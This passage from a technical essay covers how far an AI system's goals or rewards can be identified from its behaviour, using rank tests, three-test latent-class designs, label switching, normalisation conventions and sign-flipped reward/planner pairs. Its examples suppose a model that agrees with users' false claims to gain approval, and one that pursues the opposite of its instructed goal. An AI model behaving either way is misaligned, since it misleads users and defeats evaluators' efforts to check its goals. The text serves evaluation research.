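The two rows are not multiples of each other, so the rank is 2. With four rewards, that leaves two flat directions, which are changes to the rewards that make both rows add up to zero. One is to raise all four rewards equally. Another is to add 1 to the reward for switching from A, subtract 1 from the reward for staying in B, and subtract 2 from the reward for switching from B. The first row then gives $0.673-0.443-0.230=0$ and the second gives $-0.327-1.443+1.770=0$. This change turns Reward 1 into Reward 2, so we have found potential shaping from the derivatives without using any theorem about it.

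The same steps work for a model that exists only as a program. One changes each parameter by a small amount, reruns the program, records the changes in the predicted probabilities, and computes the rank of the resulting table. Doing this at a few randomly chosen parameter values as well as at the fitted one helps because the rank can drop at special points. Shaping gives a straight line, but in most models the family can curve, so a flat direction shows only the family's initial direction. To follow the family further, one takes a small step, recomputes the flat direction, and repeats.

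### What full rank leaves open

Suppose a system cares about accuracy and approval with weights $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$, and a separate coefficient $\beta$ measures how consistently it acts on them. If $\beta$ is negative, the system tends to pick the option it values less. An observer asks it some questions where only accuracy is at stake and others where only approval is. The log-odds of the accurate answer on the first kind are $\beta\cos\varphi$, and the log-odds of the popular answer on the second kind are $\beta\sin\varphi$. The observer measures these as 0.6 and 0.8.

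One solution is $\beta=1$ with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The other is $\beta=-1$ with weights of −0.6 and −0.8, which describes a system that aims to be wrong and disliked but consistently fails at both. The table of derivatives has determinant $\beta$, which is non-zero at both solutions, so each passes the rank test. The test does not detect the other solution because derivatives only describe what happens nearby. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this ambiguity.

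Finding distant alternatives requires a different search. A natural first step is to test the formula for symmetries by exchanging two parameters, or flipping the signs of several at once, and checking whether the predictions stay the same. It also helps to fit the model from many random starting points and list the distinct solutions. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) caution in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* that restarts are a valid check only if one knows that the number of solutions is finite. They also point out that a model can have more solutions than its known symmetries account for.

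Full rank is sometimes enough to rule out separate alternatives as well as a continuous family. *Rothenberg (1971)*, a set of online notes on Rothenberg's paper, gives a global result for exponential families, in which the log-probability is linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. If the information matrix is non-singular throughout a convex set containing the possible parameter values, each value is globally identified. The softmax model for Ana and Ben's weights has this form, so once they have both kinds of question, only one pair $(a,b)$ fits. The sign ambiguity came from adding $\beta$ as a free parameter. For nonlinear models in general, Dufour and Hsiao say that the available mathematics establishes only local properties.

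### Two tests and three tests

Many evaluations allow the goal to vary between episodes. Suppose that a model pursues either accuracy or approval in each episode, that an evaluator gives it two pass/fail tests, such as whether it corrects a user's false claim, and that the two results are independent given the goal. There are five unknowns: the share of episodes with the accuracy goal, and the pass rate on each test under each goal. The evaluator observes the share of episodes with each of the four combinations of results. Because the four shares add up to one, they provide only three independent quantities.

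Suppose the model pursues accuracy in half of the episodes and approval in the other half, and that it independently passes each test 90% of the time when pursuing accuracy and 10% of the time when pursuing approval. It then passes both tests in $\tfrac12(0.81+0.01)=41\%$ of episodes, fails both in 41%, and gets each of the two mixed results in 9%. Other explanations predict the same percentages.

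| Share of episodes with the accuracy goal | Pass rates under accuracy | Pass rates under approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0.82 | 0 and 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.990 and 0.990 | 0.173 and 0.173 |

In the top row, each test is wrong about the goal 10% of the time. In the middle row, one test is always right and the other is wrong 18% of the time. In the bottom row, the accuracy goal is the less common of the two. Even with unlimited episodes, the evaluator can't tell which tests to trust or how often the model pursues accuracy.

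A formula shows why. Let $w$ be the share of accuracy episodes and $d_1$ and $d_2$ the gaps between the two goals' pass rates on each test. The covariance of the results is

$$c_{12}=w(1-w)\,d_1d_2.$$

The top row gives $0.25\times0.8\times0.8=0.16$ and the middle row gives $0.25\times1\times0.64=0.16$. The evaluator knows only this product and the two average pass rates. The derivatives of these three quantities have rank 3, which leaves two flat directions. One direction widens the gap on one test and narrows it on the other. The second lowers $w$ and raises all four pass rates. Starting from the top row, for instance, each pass rate rises by 0.008 as $w$ falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

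A third test with the same pass rates, also independent of the others given the goal, adds two unknowns, making seven. There are eight combinations of results, so the evaluator also has seven observed quantities. The middle row no longer works. Its gap of 1 on the first test means the third test would need a gap of 0.64 to produce a covariance of 0.16 between them, but its gap of 0.64 on the second test means the third would need a gap of 1.

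The three covariances can be combined to isolate one gap at a time, and the average product of all three deviations from the mean supplies the weight:

$$\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}=w(1-w)\,d_1^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(x_1-m_1)(x_2-m_2)(x_3-m_3)\big]=w(1-w)(1-2w)\,d_1d_2d_3.$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and $m_i$ is the average pass rate. In the example, the triple product is zero but the gaps are not, so $w=0.5$. The ratio of covariances is 0.16, so each gap is 0.8 or −0.8, and all three gaps have the same sign because the covariances are positive. The two solutions describe the same pair of goals with the names swapped, so this is a naming ambiguity.

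*Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) finds that three occasions of choice are generally enough to identify the types of decision-maker in a mixed population, and two are not, provided the types can differ enough in what they choose. The same threshold holds for a single decision-maker who moves between mental states.

Human judgements of AI answers raise a similar problem. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) consider raters choosing the better of two answers. An even split could come from raters who all choose at random, from two camps with firm and opposite views, or from raters who would all rather abstain. Anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference, so the same data fit a two-dimensional region of possible values for the amount of lasting disagreement between raters and the share of hidden abstentions.

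Asking the same rater twice removes one of these dimensions, and an abstain button removes the other. The lasting disagreement is twice the difference between how often two raters disagree and how often one rater disagrees with themselves. This is a single number, a variance, and two labels per rater don't show what kind of population produced it. A value of 0.64 fits two equal camps that each favour their answer 90% of the time. It also fits a population in which 64% have firm views, evenly divided, and the remaining 36% answer at random.

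### More goals, and what "generic" means

Joseph Kruskal proved a general version of the three-test result in 1977. Suppose there are $r$ goals and three tests, each with any number of possible outcomes. For each test, write a table with one row per goal, listing the probability of each outcome. The Kruskal rank of the table is the largest number $I$ such that every set of $I$ rows is linearly independent. If every goal sometimes occurs and

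$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ge 2r+2,$$

the distribution of results determines the weights and all the probabilities, up to the order of the labels. With two goals and pass/fail tests, each table has a Kruskal rank of 2 as long as its two pass rates differ, and $2+2+2$ is exactly the 6 required. A test with the same pass rate under both goals has a Kruskal rank of 1, and the condition fails. It ought to, because that test carries no information about the goal and the evaluator is back to two tests.

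With three goals, the requirement rises to 8, which three pass/fail tests can't meet. Allman and colleagues solve this by grouping tests. Five pass/fail tests in groups of two, two and one act like three tests with four, four and two outcomes. The Kruskal ranks of these three grouped tests are normally 3, 3 and 2, which add up to 8. In general, $2\lceil\log_2 r\rceil+1$ pass/fail tests are enough for $r$ goals, so five are also enough for four goals and seven for up to eight.

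Just comparing the number of unknowns with the number of observed quantities can mislead, even when there are fewer unknowns. Allman and colleagues cite an example of Leo Goodman's with three classes and four pass/fail tests, which has 14 unknowns and 15 observed quantities. The distributions that the model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so a continuous family of solutions fits each typical distribution. Computing the rank would reveal this, because the rank is 13, one less than the number of unknowns.

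The bundling result holds *generically*, meaning for all parameter values except those that satisfy certain polynomial equations. These exceptions have zero volume in the parameter space, so the probability of choosing one at random is zero. Allman and colleagues conclude that generic identifiability is usually enough for data analysis.

That conclusion is less reassuring when the special equation expresses something that might well be true. *Blessing of dependence* (Gu, 2022) studies people or systems with several yes/no traits, each measured by its own tests. When each trait has exactly two tests, the parameters are identified if and only if the traits are statistically dependent. A test of one trait gives some information about a related trait, so it can serve as that trait's missing third test. If the traits are unrelated, each has only its own two tests, and a continuous family of parameter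 values fits the results equally well. Independence is an ordinary scientific hypothesis, and a designer might even aim for it. Researchers can check for it by testing whether the results for different traits are related.

Dependence over time can help in the same way. Suppose there is only one pass/fail test, but the model's goal tends to persist from one episode to the next. This is a hidden Markov model. Allman and colleagues show that, with two goals, the results of three consecutive episodes generically determine the pass rates and the rates of switching between goals. If the model instead picks its goal afresh each time, the record determines only the overall pass rate.

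### Sources that can be rotated

Goals may also vary by degree. Suppose an evaluator records two scores per episode, each a weighted sum of two independent drives whose strengths vary between episodes. *Independent component analysis* is a method for estimating the weights from the scores alone. Researchers who break down a neural network's activations into features face a related problem.

Suppose each drive has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One explanation is that each score equals one drive. Another is that the scores are $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$, which rotates the drives by 45 degrees and flips the sign of one. If the drives follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), both explanations predict two independent Gaussian scores with variance 1, and so does every other angle of rotation. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives the general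 result that any rotation or reflection of Gaussian sources leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

Now suppose that each drive is a coin flip, either +1 or −1. If each score equals one drive, the data fall on the four corners $(\pm1,\pm1)$. If the scores mix the drives, the data fall on $(\pm1.41,0)$ and $(0,\pm1.41)$, so a scatter plot would distinguish the two cases.

One method uses excess kurtosis, a statistic that is 0 for a Gaussian and −2 for a fair coin flip. Forré shows that the excess kurtosis of a mixture $w_1s_1+w_2s_2$ with $w_1^2+w_2^2=1$ is $w_1^4k_1+w_2^4k_2$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the values for the separate drives. If the drives are coin flips, it is −2 for a pure drive and −1 halfway between the two, so one can find the drives by looking for the most extreme value. This search can't identify Gaussian drives, because every mixture of them has an excess kurtosis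 of 0. Other departures from the Gaussian shape can also identify the drives, even when their excess kurtosis is 0.

According to *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024), the weights are identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. Even then, the order, sign and scale of the sources are undetermined. Scale is a continuous ambiguity and would show up in the rank test, but setting each variance to 1 removes it. With two drives, that leaves two possible orders and four combinations of signs, which give eight equivalent solutions.

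*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) identifies non-Gaussianity as the fundamental difference between this method and classical factor analysis, whose factors are also independent. The number of scores and the number of drives are the same in both cases. The shape of the drives' distribution determines whether an evaluator faces eight alternatives or a continuum.

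### Where the rank test misleads

Rothenberg's theorem covers only regular points. *Identification in Parametric Models* (2022), a note that shares his title, gives an example that includes a point that isn't regular. An observation has mean $\theta^2$ and variance 1, so the information is $4\theta^2$. At $\theta=1$ the information is 4, which passes the test, although $\theta=-1$ fits equally well. At $\theta=0$ the information is zero, but no other value of $\theta$ fits. The theorem doesn't apply at $\theta=0$ because the rank drops only at that point.

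A drop in rank can also reflect a real failure of identification. The system with consistency $\beta$ and weights $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$ fails this way at $\beta=0$, where it chooses at random and every $\varphi$ fits its behaviour. An isolated zero is therefore a reason to examine the model itself more closely. When the goal is an arbitrary function instead of a finite list of parameters, full rank may not be enough. *Local Identification of Nonparametric and Semiparametric Models* (Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2014) shows that nonlinear models of this kind often need further conditions.

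A parameter that is identified at a singular point can still be hard to estimate precisely. With 10,000 observations, the mean in the $\theta^2$ example has a standard error of 0.01. If the true $\theta$ is 1, this gives an error of about 0.005 in $\theta$. If the true $\theta$ is 0, the sample mean could easily be 0.01, which corresponds to a $\theta$ of 0.1. Reducing that error of 0.1 by a factor of ten would take 10,000 times as much data. Dufour and Hsiao credit Denis Sargan with the general point that, in finite samples, an estimator at a singular point is hard to distinguish from that of an unidentified model.

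Weak identification causes similar trouble even where the matrix has full rank. In the earlier case of one conflicting question in a thousand, Ana and Ben's information matrix has full rank, but its eigenvalues are about 0.39 and 0.0005. After 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.02 for $a+b$ and 0.63 for $a-b$. Reporting only that the matrix has full rank would hide this difference, so it is better to convert the smallest eigenvalue into a standard error and check whether that is small enough for the purpose.

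The three-test design has the same weakness when the goals produce similar behaviour. With pass rates of 0.55 and 0.45, the covariance between two tests falls from 0.16 to 0.0025. After 10,000 episodes, the standard error of the estimated covariance is also 0.0025. Estimating the covariance to within 10% would take about a million episodes.

All these calculations assume the right number of goals, which Allman and colleagues say they take as known. Assuming too many creates a continuous family unrelated to the system. Suppose a model has two goals and the evaluator fits three. The third can have zero weight and any pass rates, or it can duplicate one of the real goals and share its weight in any proportion. Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh call this degenerate nonidentifiability. They note that in Bayesian fitting, a setting of the prior can determine whether the surplus class (here, the third goal)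 ends up empty or merges with another as the data accumulate. An evaluator could therefore report a dormant third goal, or two nearly identical ones, because of a software default.

Assuming too few goals can be harder to notice. Suppose an AI has three equally common goals, with pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on every test. After three tests, a two-goal model with equal weights and pass rates of about 0.83 and 0.17 exactly reproduces the frequencies of all eight pass/fail patterns. It has full rank, and its only remaining ambiguity is which goal gets which label. A fourth test reveals a small error. The two-goal model predicts that 23.4% of episodes will pass all four tests, and the actual figure is 24.0%. The evaluator would need more than 20,000 episodes before that difference was twice its standard error.

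## What a naming convention settles and what it does not

Three suitable tests let an evaluator recover the frequencies and pass rates of two goals, but not which one to call "goal 1". Choosing is trivial in theory, but software has to apply the choice to thousands of estimates, and a poor rule can spoil the results. Some alternative interpretations also seem only to rename the goals but actually attribute opposite aims to the system.

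### How averaging hides the goals

Suppose each episode has three prompts, each containing a false claim by the user. The model agrees with each claim 20% of the time under one goal and 80% under the other, and the two goals are equally common. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, the probabilities of the parameter values before seeing any data, and updates it with the data to produce a *posterior*, the probabilities afterwards. The usual software represents the posterior as a long list of random draws, each containing a value for every parameter.

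One draw might put goal 1's agreement rate at 0.21 and goal 2's at 0.79. A later draw might put them at 0.80 and 0.19, a swap that statisticians call *label switching*. If the prior treats the goals alike, both labellings are equally probable and in the long run each appears in half of the draws, so the average rate is 0.5 for both goals.

The averages describe a model that behaves the same way in every episode. Such a model would agree with all three claims in 12.5% of episodes, but both labellings predict 26%. Each rate also seems to have a standard deviation of about 0.3, even if the data determine the two rates to within 0.01. Stephens (2000), in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models*, warned that for this reason the common practice of reporting posterior means often gives nonsensical answers.

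A set of crab measurements shows the effect. In 1894 Karl Pearson analysed the ratio of forehead to body length in 1,000 crabs, which the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon suspected were two subspecies. Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, fitted two groups to the same data. Before they dealt with label switching, both groups had the same estimated mean, and every crab had about a one-half probability of belonging to either. Yet the draws for each mean had two clear peaks, one for each suspected subspecies.

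A sampler whose labels never switch may be exploring poorly. Jasra and colleagues also simulated data from four well-separated groups, which have 24 possible labellings, and ran a standard sampler for 150,000 iterations. It stayed in one labelling throughout. The estimates looked fine, but a sampler that can't get from one labelling to another might also miss an explanation that differs in more than its labels. A sampler designed to make larger jumps reached 22 of the 24 labellings. Jasra and colleagues therefore treat visiting every labelling as a minimum requirement for convergence, and settle the names afterwards.

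### Ordering the goals

The simplest way to make the names consistent is to choose a rule that only one labelling satisfies, such as "goal 1 is the goal with the lower agreement rate", rename the goals in each draw to fit it, and then average the rates. In the example this gives 0.2 and 0.8, because the two rates are so far apart that the same goal has the lower rate in every draw.

Defining goal 1 as the more frequent goal can also mislead when the two goals are about equally frequent. Suppose one goal has an agreement rate of 0.8 and the other 0.2, and the first accounts for about 51% of episodes, with a posterior standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Its share is above one half in 69% of the posterior draws, so it is labelled "goal 1" in those draws and "goal 2" in the other 31%. The average agreement rates are then 0.61 for goal 1 and 0.39 for goal 2. A 95% region for goal 1's rate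 has two separate pieces, one near 0.8 and the other near 0.2.

With sixteen times as much data, the standard deviation would fall to half a point, and the rule would still misname the goals in about 2% of draws. If the goals are exactly equally common, no amount of data will make the rule name them consistently.

Hamilton, Waggoner and Zha describe the general problem in *Normalization in Econometrics* (2007). A normalisation picks an estimate and also determines which other values count as close to it. A poor one can therefore produce distributions with several peaks, confidence intervals split into separate pieces, and a very misleading picture of the uncertainty.

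This can happen even with a single parameter. Hamilton and colleagues consider observations that equal $\sigma$ times standard normal noise. The values $\sigma$ and $-\sigma$ fit equally well, and the sensible convention is to make $\sigma$ positive. A perverse convention could make $\sigma$ positive if its size is below 2 and negative otherwise. This also picks one value from each pair. But if the true size is 2, estimates of 1.95 and 2.05 become 1.95 and −2.05, which average to −0.05. That would mean there was hardly any noise.

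Hamilton and colleagues propose that the boundary of the allowed region should lie where the model is locally unidentified. The rule "Goal 1 is the more frequent" puts the boundary where the goals are equally frequent, but the three prompts still distinguish the goals there. The best estimate can therefore sit on the boundary, with good solutions on both sides under different names. Ordering the goals by their agreement rate on one of the prompts puts the boundary where they have the same rate on that prompt. Only the other two prompts can then distinguish the goals, which leaves a continuous family of solutions. If the estimates come close to this boundary, the goals are hard to tell apart, and the naming rule is not the cause.

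This solution works less well with a fourth prompt. If the goals tie on one prompt, the other three are still informative, so the model is still identified at the boundary. But suppose that both goals have a rate of 0.5 on the first prompt and that each estimate has an independent error of 0.1. Sorting the draws by that prompt gives average rates of 0.44 and 0.56, even though the true rates are equal, and mixes up the two goals' rates on the other three prompts. Jasra and colleagues consider it almost impossible to find a suitable ordering for problems with many measurements.

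### Matching the draws, or avoiding labels

Stephens developed an alternative that needs no ordering. The algorithm first computes, for each draw, the probability that each episode came from each goal. It averages these probabilities over all draws using the current names, then renames the goals within each draw to bring that draw's probabilities as close as possible to the average. It repeats these last two steps until the names stop changing.

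For example, suppose the average so far gives two episodes probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 of coming from goal 1, and a new draw gives them 0.08 and 0.92. Stephens measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The mismatch is 4.33 with the draw's original goal names. Swapping the names changes the draw's probabilities to 0.92 and 0.08 and reduces the mismatch to 0.01, so we swap them. The algorithm can get stuck at a local optimum, so it needs to be run from several starting points.

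This works in the example with nearly equal frequencies. The more common goal varies from draw to draw, but the draws all group the same episodes together, so matching the draws recovers the rates of 0.2 and 0.8.

Jasra and colleagues compared the two methods on the speeds of 82 galaxies, in thousands of kilometres per second. They fitted six groups and estimated the mean of each.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
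|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sorted by mean** | 8.07 | 16.46 | 19.90 | 22.21 | 25.62 | 34.84 |
| **Matched by Stephens's method** | 9.71 | 19.01 | 19.88 | 22.71 | 22.86 | 32.92 |

Both rows add up to about 127.1, because renaming only moves values between groups. But sorting spreads the estimates further apart. It assigns the lowest value in each draw to group 1, whichever group that value belongs to, so group 1's mean can't be higher than the lowest mean under matching. The fifth group's mean changes most, from 22.86 under matching to 25.62 under sorting.

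Matching makes assumptions too. Jasra and colleagues see it as an automatic way of finding a constraint, and on the crab data it ended up ordering the groups by their means. It also can't reconcile draws that differ in more than their names. They call this *genuine multimodality* and say that it occurs quite often. The peaks then represent competing explanations of the data, and an average across them is as meaningless as the original 0.5. It is better to report each explanation separately, with its probability.

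A third option is to report only quantities that don't depend on the names. Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh point out that these need no relabelling, so the unsorted draws give the right values. One such quantity is the 26% chance that the model agrees with all three claims. Another is the probability that two episodes had the same goal, which is about 97% if the model agreed with every claim in both episodes and 3% if it agreed with every claim in one and none in the other.

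The lowest group mean doesn't depend on the names either, so 8.07 is a valid answer to a question about the lowest mean. Reading it as the mean of a particular group of galaxies is a mistake. For quantities that do vary within an equivalence class, Gao (2026) points out that any unique value comes from the normalisation, not the model.

### Conventions that contain a claim

Macroeconomists have had to be especially careful about this because their conventions often come bundled with assumptions. A *vector autoregression* forecasts several economic series, such as output and interest rates, from their own past values. A *structural* vector autoregression also explains the forecast errors as the combined effect of underlying shocks, such as a change in monetary policy or a jump in demand. In symbols,

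$$u_t=L_0\,\varepsilon_t,\qquad \Sigma=L_0\,\Omega\,L_0',$$

where $u_t$ contains the forecast errors, $\varepsilon_t$ the shocks, and $L_0$ the immediate effect of each shock on each series. $\Omega$ contains the variances of the shocks. The data determine $\Sigma$, the covariance of the errors, but many different sets of effects imply the same $\Sigma$. With Gaussian shocks, one can rotate them without changing the fit, just as with Gaussian drives.

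*Inference Based on Scale, Label, and Economic Restrictions* (Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner, 2026) distinguishes three types of assumptions that economists use to choose among these sets.

- A *scale* restriction sets the unit in which to measure a shock. Changing the unit can satisfy it for almost any parameter values, and it never limits the shock's direction.
- A *label* restriction determines which direction of a shock counts as positive, for example whether a positive monetary shock means tighter or looser policy. Reversing signs can satisfy it for almost any parameter values, and it never limits the shock's size.
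- An *economic* restriction covers anything else. It comes out the same however one rescales the shocks or reverses their signs, so no choice of convention can make it true.

Here "label" refers only to direction. Exchanging two shocks counts as an economic change because the names "monetary policy" and "demand" describe the shocks, whereas the names "goal 1" and "goal 2" are arbitrary.

Arias and colleagues prove that any restriction is a combination of these three, provided that it doesn't tie direction to size. A rule that a shock's effect must be either +1 or −2 would be an exception, but they know of no study that uses such a rule, and they give a modified theorem that covers it. Suppose an economist requires a positive demand shock to raise both price and quantity. The claim that price and quantity move in the same direction is economic, and calling the upward direction positive is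 a label. If a shock raises the price and lowers the quantity, reversing its sign still leaves them moving in opposite directions.

A single line of algebra can contain more than one type of restriction. Setting a shock's effect on some series to 1 fixes the unit and, because 1 is positive, also the direction. A restriction on scale alone would set the square of the effect to 1, which allows both 1 and −1.

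### The monetary-policy example

This distinction matters in a dispute about nearly a hundred macroeconomic studies. In 2018 Baumeister and Hamilton estimated a model of US output, inflation and the federal funds rate, the interest rate the central bank steers. They scaled the monetary shock to raise this rate by a quarter of a percentage point. Output then seemed more likely to rise than to fall, which is a worrying result for a tightening of policy. They wrote that they had imposed no sign restrictions, and they blamed a prior that many other studies also use.

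Arias and colleagues trace the result to how the shock is scaled. Requiring the shock to raise the interest rate by 25 basis points fixes its direction as well as its size. When they instead set the variance of the shock to 1, which fixes only its size, the estimated response of output was symmetric around zero. When they also required the interest rate to rise, the positive response returned almost unchanged.

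Suppose, for example, that the forecast errors for the interest rate and output each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Each possible shock then corresponds to an angle $\theta$, and changes the interest rate by $\cos\theta$ and output by $0.5\cos\theta+0.87\sin\theta$. Every angle fits the data equally well. Over the full circle, output rises at exactly half of the angles. If we keep only the angles at which the interest rate rises, from −90° to 90°, output rises at every angle above −30°, which is two-thirds of them. If the correlation were zero, the share would be half. Arias and colleagues prove that, under the same uniform prior over rotations, once the interest rate has to rise, the response of output is symmetric only if the correlation is zero.

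The sign rule is perhaps less responsible than this suggests. The interest rate and output move in the same direction at two-thirds of the angles whether or not we impose it. Without the rule, tightenings that raise output and loosenings that lower it cancel out when averaged, much as averaging unlabelled draws turned 0.2 and 0.8 into 0.5. The larger weakness is that the exercise doesn't identify the shock as monetary policy, so it could be any shock that raises the interest rate. The two-thirds figure also depends on weighting all angles equally.

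Arias and colleagues propose that economists who want to choose the size of a shock but not its direction let it raise or lower the interest rate by 25 basis points. Waggoner and Zha (2000) had already found that how economists implement a normalisation can affect their conclusions about a shock's effects.

### The counterpart in a claim about goals

Suppose an evaluator reports that, with the weight on accuracy set to 1, the model's weight on approval is 1.33. This could come from the earlier example, in which the log-odds were 0.6 for the accurate answer and 0.8 for the popular one. Setting the accuracy weight to 1 chooses a unit and also makes the weight positive. If we fix only its size, the same log-odds also fit weights of −1 and −1.33, with a consistency coefficient $\beta$ of −0.6 instead of 0.6.

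The evaluator can report the ratio of 1.33 because it is the same in both solutions, but the claim that the model values accuracy at all came from the normalisation.

The algebra is the same as for the monetary shock, but assuming a sign only fixes a label for a shock, whereas it makes a substantive claim about a goal. A tightening of −1 is the same event as a loosening of 1. But a model that tries to be accurate has a different goal from one that tries to be inaccurate and reliably fails, even if they give the same answers.

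A name that describes a goal can also contain a claim. In the example with the false claims, an evaluator might call the goal with the 0.8 agreement rate "approval", which offers an explanation where "goal 2" would only be a label. The model might agree in those episodes because it wants to please the user, because it gives users' statements more credence, or because agreeing ends the conversation sooner. No method of sorting draws can choose between these explanations. One way to test such a name is to swap it with the other goal's name throughout the report and check whether the evaluator would still accept every sentence, as they would with "goal 1" and "goal 2".

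### When the sign is the question

Armstrong and Mindermann give the sign problem its general form. They describe an agent by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. A planner can be rational, biased or perverse. For every planner $p$ they define a negative planner, $-p$, which does with any reward what $p$ would do with the opposite reward. It follows that

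$$(-p)(-R)=p(-(-R))=p(R).$$

The pair $(-p,-R)$ therefore gives the same policy as $(p,R)$. If $p$ maximises reward, $-p$ minimises it, so $(-p,-R)$ is the sign-flipped agent, whose goal is the opposite of $R$ but which systematically fails to achieve it.

Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with the familiar freedom to rescale a reward. Multiplying a reward by 2 is harmless because it preserves the ranking of outcomes, whereas multiplying it by −1 reverses that ranking.

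Suppose a system always sends the correct draft, and its reward is 0 for a wrong draft and either 1 or −1 for a correct one. Someone choosing drafts on its behalf should choose the correct draft if the reward is 1 and the wrong one if it is −1. If each reading has probability one half, the average reward is 0 for either draft, so the system seems indifferent. This resembles the average of 0.5 under label switching, but in that case sorting the draws recovered the answer. Here, a rule such as "the weight on accuracy is positive" would remove one reading without any evidence against it.

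The number of readings also depends on how freely the planner can vary. With $p$ fixed up to its sign, the draft-sending system's log has two readings, one in which the system always gets what it wants and one in which it never does. If any planner is allowed, Armstrong and Mindermann show that every reward is compatible with every deterministic policy, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that policy. For example, the system could have a reward of zero for everything and a planner that sends correct drafts regardless, so the same log also fits a system that wants nothing.

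Most people would dismiss the system that always fails, and for practical purposes they are probably right, because it would have to work out the best action as competently as a maximiser to avoid it so reliably. But this judgement about which kinds of planner are plausible can't come from the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it can't come from a general preference for simple explanations either, since reversing both signs adds almost no complexity. The two readings would predict different behaviour if someone could alter how the system plans without altering its reward. For example, a system with the reward $-R$ and a repaired planner would start sending wrong drafts.

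### Swapping which goal leads to which outcome

A statistic that ignores the names of goals can miss whether anyone achieves them, even when the observer knows what the possible goals are. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies a person who pursues one of several goals with a machine's help. It defines *goal revelation* as the mutual information between the person's goal and what then happens, which measures in bits how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching.

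In their smallest example, two goals are equally likely, so an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The interface delivers the intended outcome 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it ends in a failure that looks the same for both goals. A delivered outcome removes all of the observer's uncertainty and a failure removes none, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the interface is rewired so that pursuing each goal leads to the other goal's outcome, an observer who knows about the rewiring can still infer the goal from any delivered outcome, and goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the person now achieves their goal 0% of the time instead of 90%.

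Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, when goals are equally likely, reassigning the outcome distributions among the goals leaves goal revelation (the mutual information between goals and outcomes) unchanged. If pursuing one goal never achieved another before the reassignment, giving every goal a different goal's distribution reduces every chance of success to zero. With three such goals, each achieved 90% of the time, swapping the distributions of only two would leave goal revelation at 1.43 bits but reduce the average success rate to 30%. No statistic that doesn't depend on how goals and outcomes are paired can guarantee success.

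A high success rate does guarantee some goal revelation. In the two-goal example, a success rate of 90% ensures at least 0.53 bits, because outcomes that usually match the goal must carry information about it.

Whether the permutation matters depends on whose goals they are. Some learning algorithms train an agent to develop distinguishable skills by maximising the same kind of mutual information. The labels "skill 1" and "skill 2" are arbitrary, so exchanging them is harmless. But someone who presses the button for coffee wants coffee, so exchanging a person's goals would be a mistake.

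A similar error could occur in a test of whether a model follows instructions. Suppose an evaluator tells a model to pursue one of two goals and trains a classifier to guess from the transcript which instruction the model received. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, the model's behaviour clearly depends on the instruction. But a model that always pursued the goal it was not given could produce the same score. The evaluator can distinguish the two cases by checking the outcomes against the recorded instructions. The sign-flipped agent is harder because there is no independent record of its goal.

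## What can be concluded when a continuous family fits

An infinite family of rewards fits the behaviour of the two-state system. It includes Reward 1, which gives 1 for staying in B, and Reward 2, which gives 1 for switching from A and −2 for switching from B. Both give 0 for everything else. Many questions about the system still have the same answer under every reward that fits. Others seem to have one answer only because somebody picked a reward and calculated with it.

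### A test for any conclusion

Let $q$ be any quantity that depends on the goal, such as the value of a plan or the system's behaviour in a new setting. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) gives the criterion that $q$ can be point-identified only if it is constant on every equivalence class.

To see why, suppose that $q$ is 3 for one goal and 7 for another goal in the same class. An observer would see the same distribution of behaviour and make the same assumptions whichever goal the system had. Any method that computes $q$ from the behaviour and the assumptions must therefore return the same number in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. Conversely, if $q$ is the same for every goal in the class, and the class contains every goal that fits, then the behaviour determines $q$ because it determines the class.

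If $q$ varies within a class and an analyst still reports a single value, that value comes from the normalisation. A proper normalisation can't narrow the range of values $q$ might have. It only replaces $q$ with a different quantity, the value of $q$ for the chosen representative. Gao suggests reading such single-value results as negative findings, or at least with great caution.

Percentages often fail the test. Gao gives the example of a day that warms from 1°C to 11°C, which is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvin, because the percentage depends on where the scale's zero is. Similarly, being in B is worth 39% more than being in A under Reward 1 and 74% less under Reward 2.

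Comparisons between plans pass the test, as long as the plans start in the same state and the environment stays the same. Take the plans "go from A to B and stay there" and "stay in A". Under Reward 1, the first plan earns 1 per step from the second step on, which is worth $0.5+0.25+\dots=1$. Under Reward 2, it earns 1 for the switch and nothing afterwards, which is also worth 1. Staying in A is worth 0 under both rewards, so the difference is 1 under both. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves the general result and shows that we can compute these differences without choosing a reward, by using the logarithm of each action's probability in its place. Here that gives −0.76 for the first plan and −1.76 for the second, so the difference is again 1.

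### Which alternatives belong in the class

Gao calls two explanations *observationally equivalent* if they predict the same data, even if one of them breaks the model's assumptions. They are *modelling equivalent* if, in addition, a transformation that preserves all the assumptions turns one into the other.

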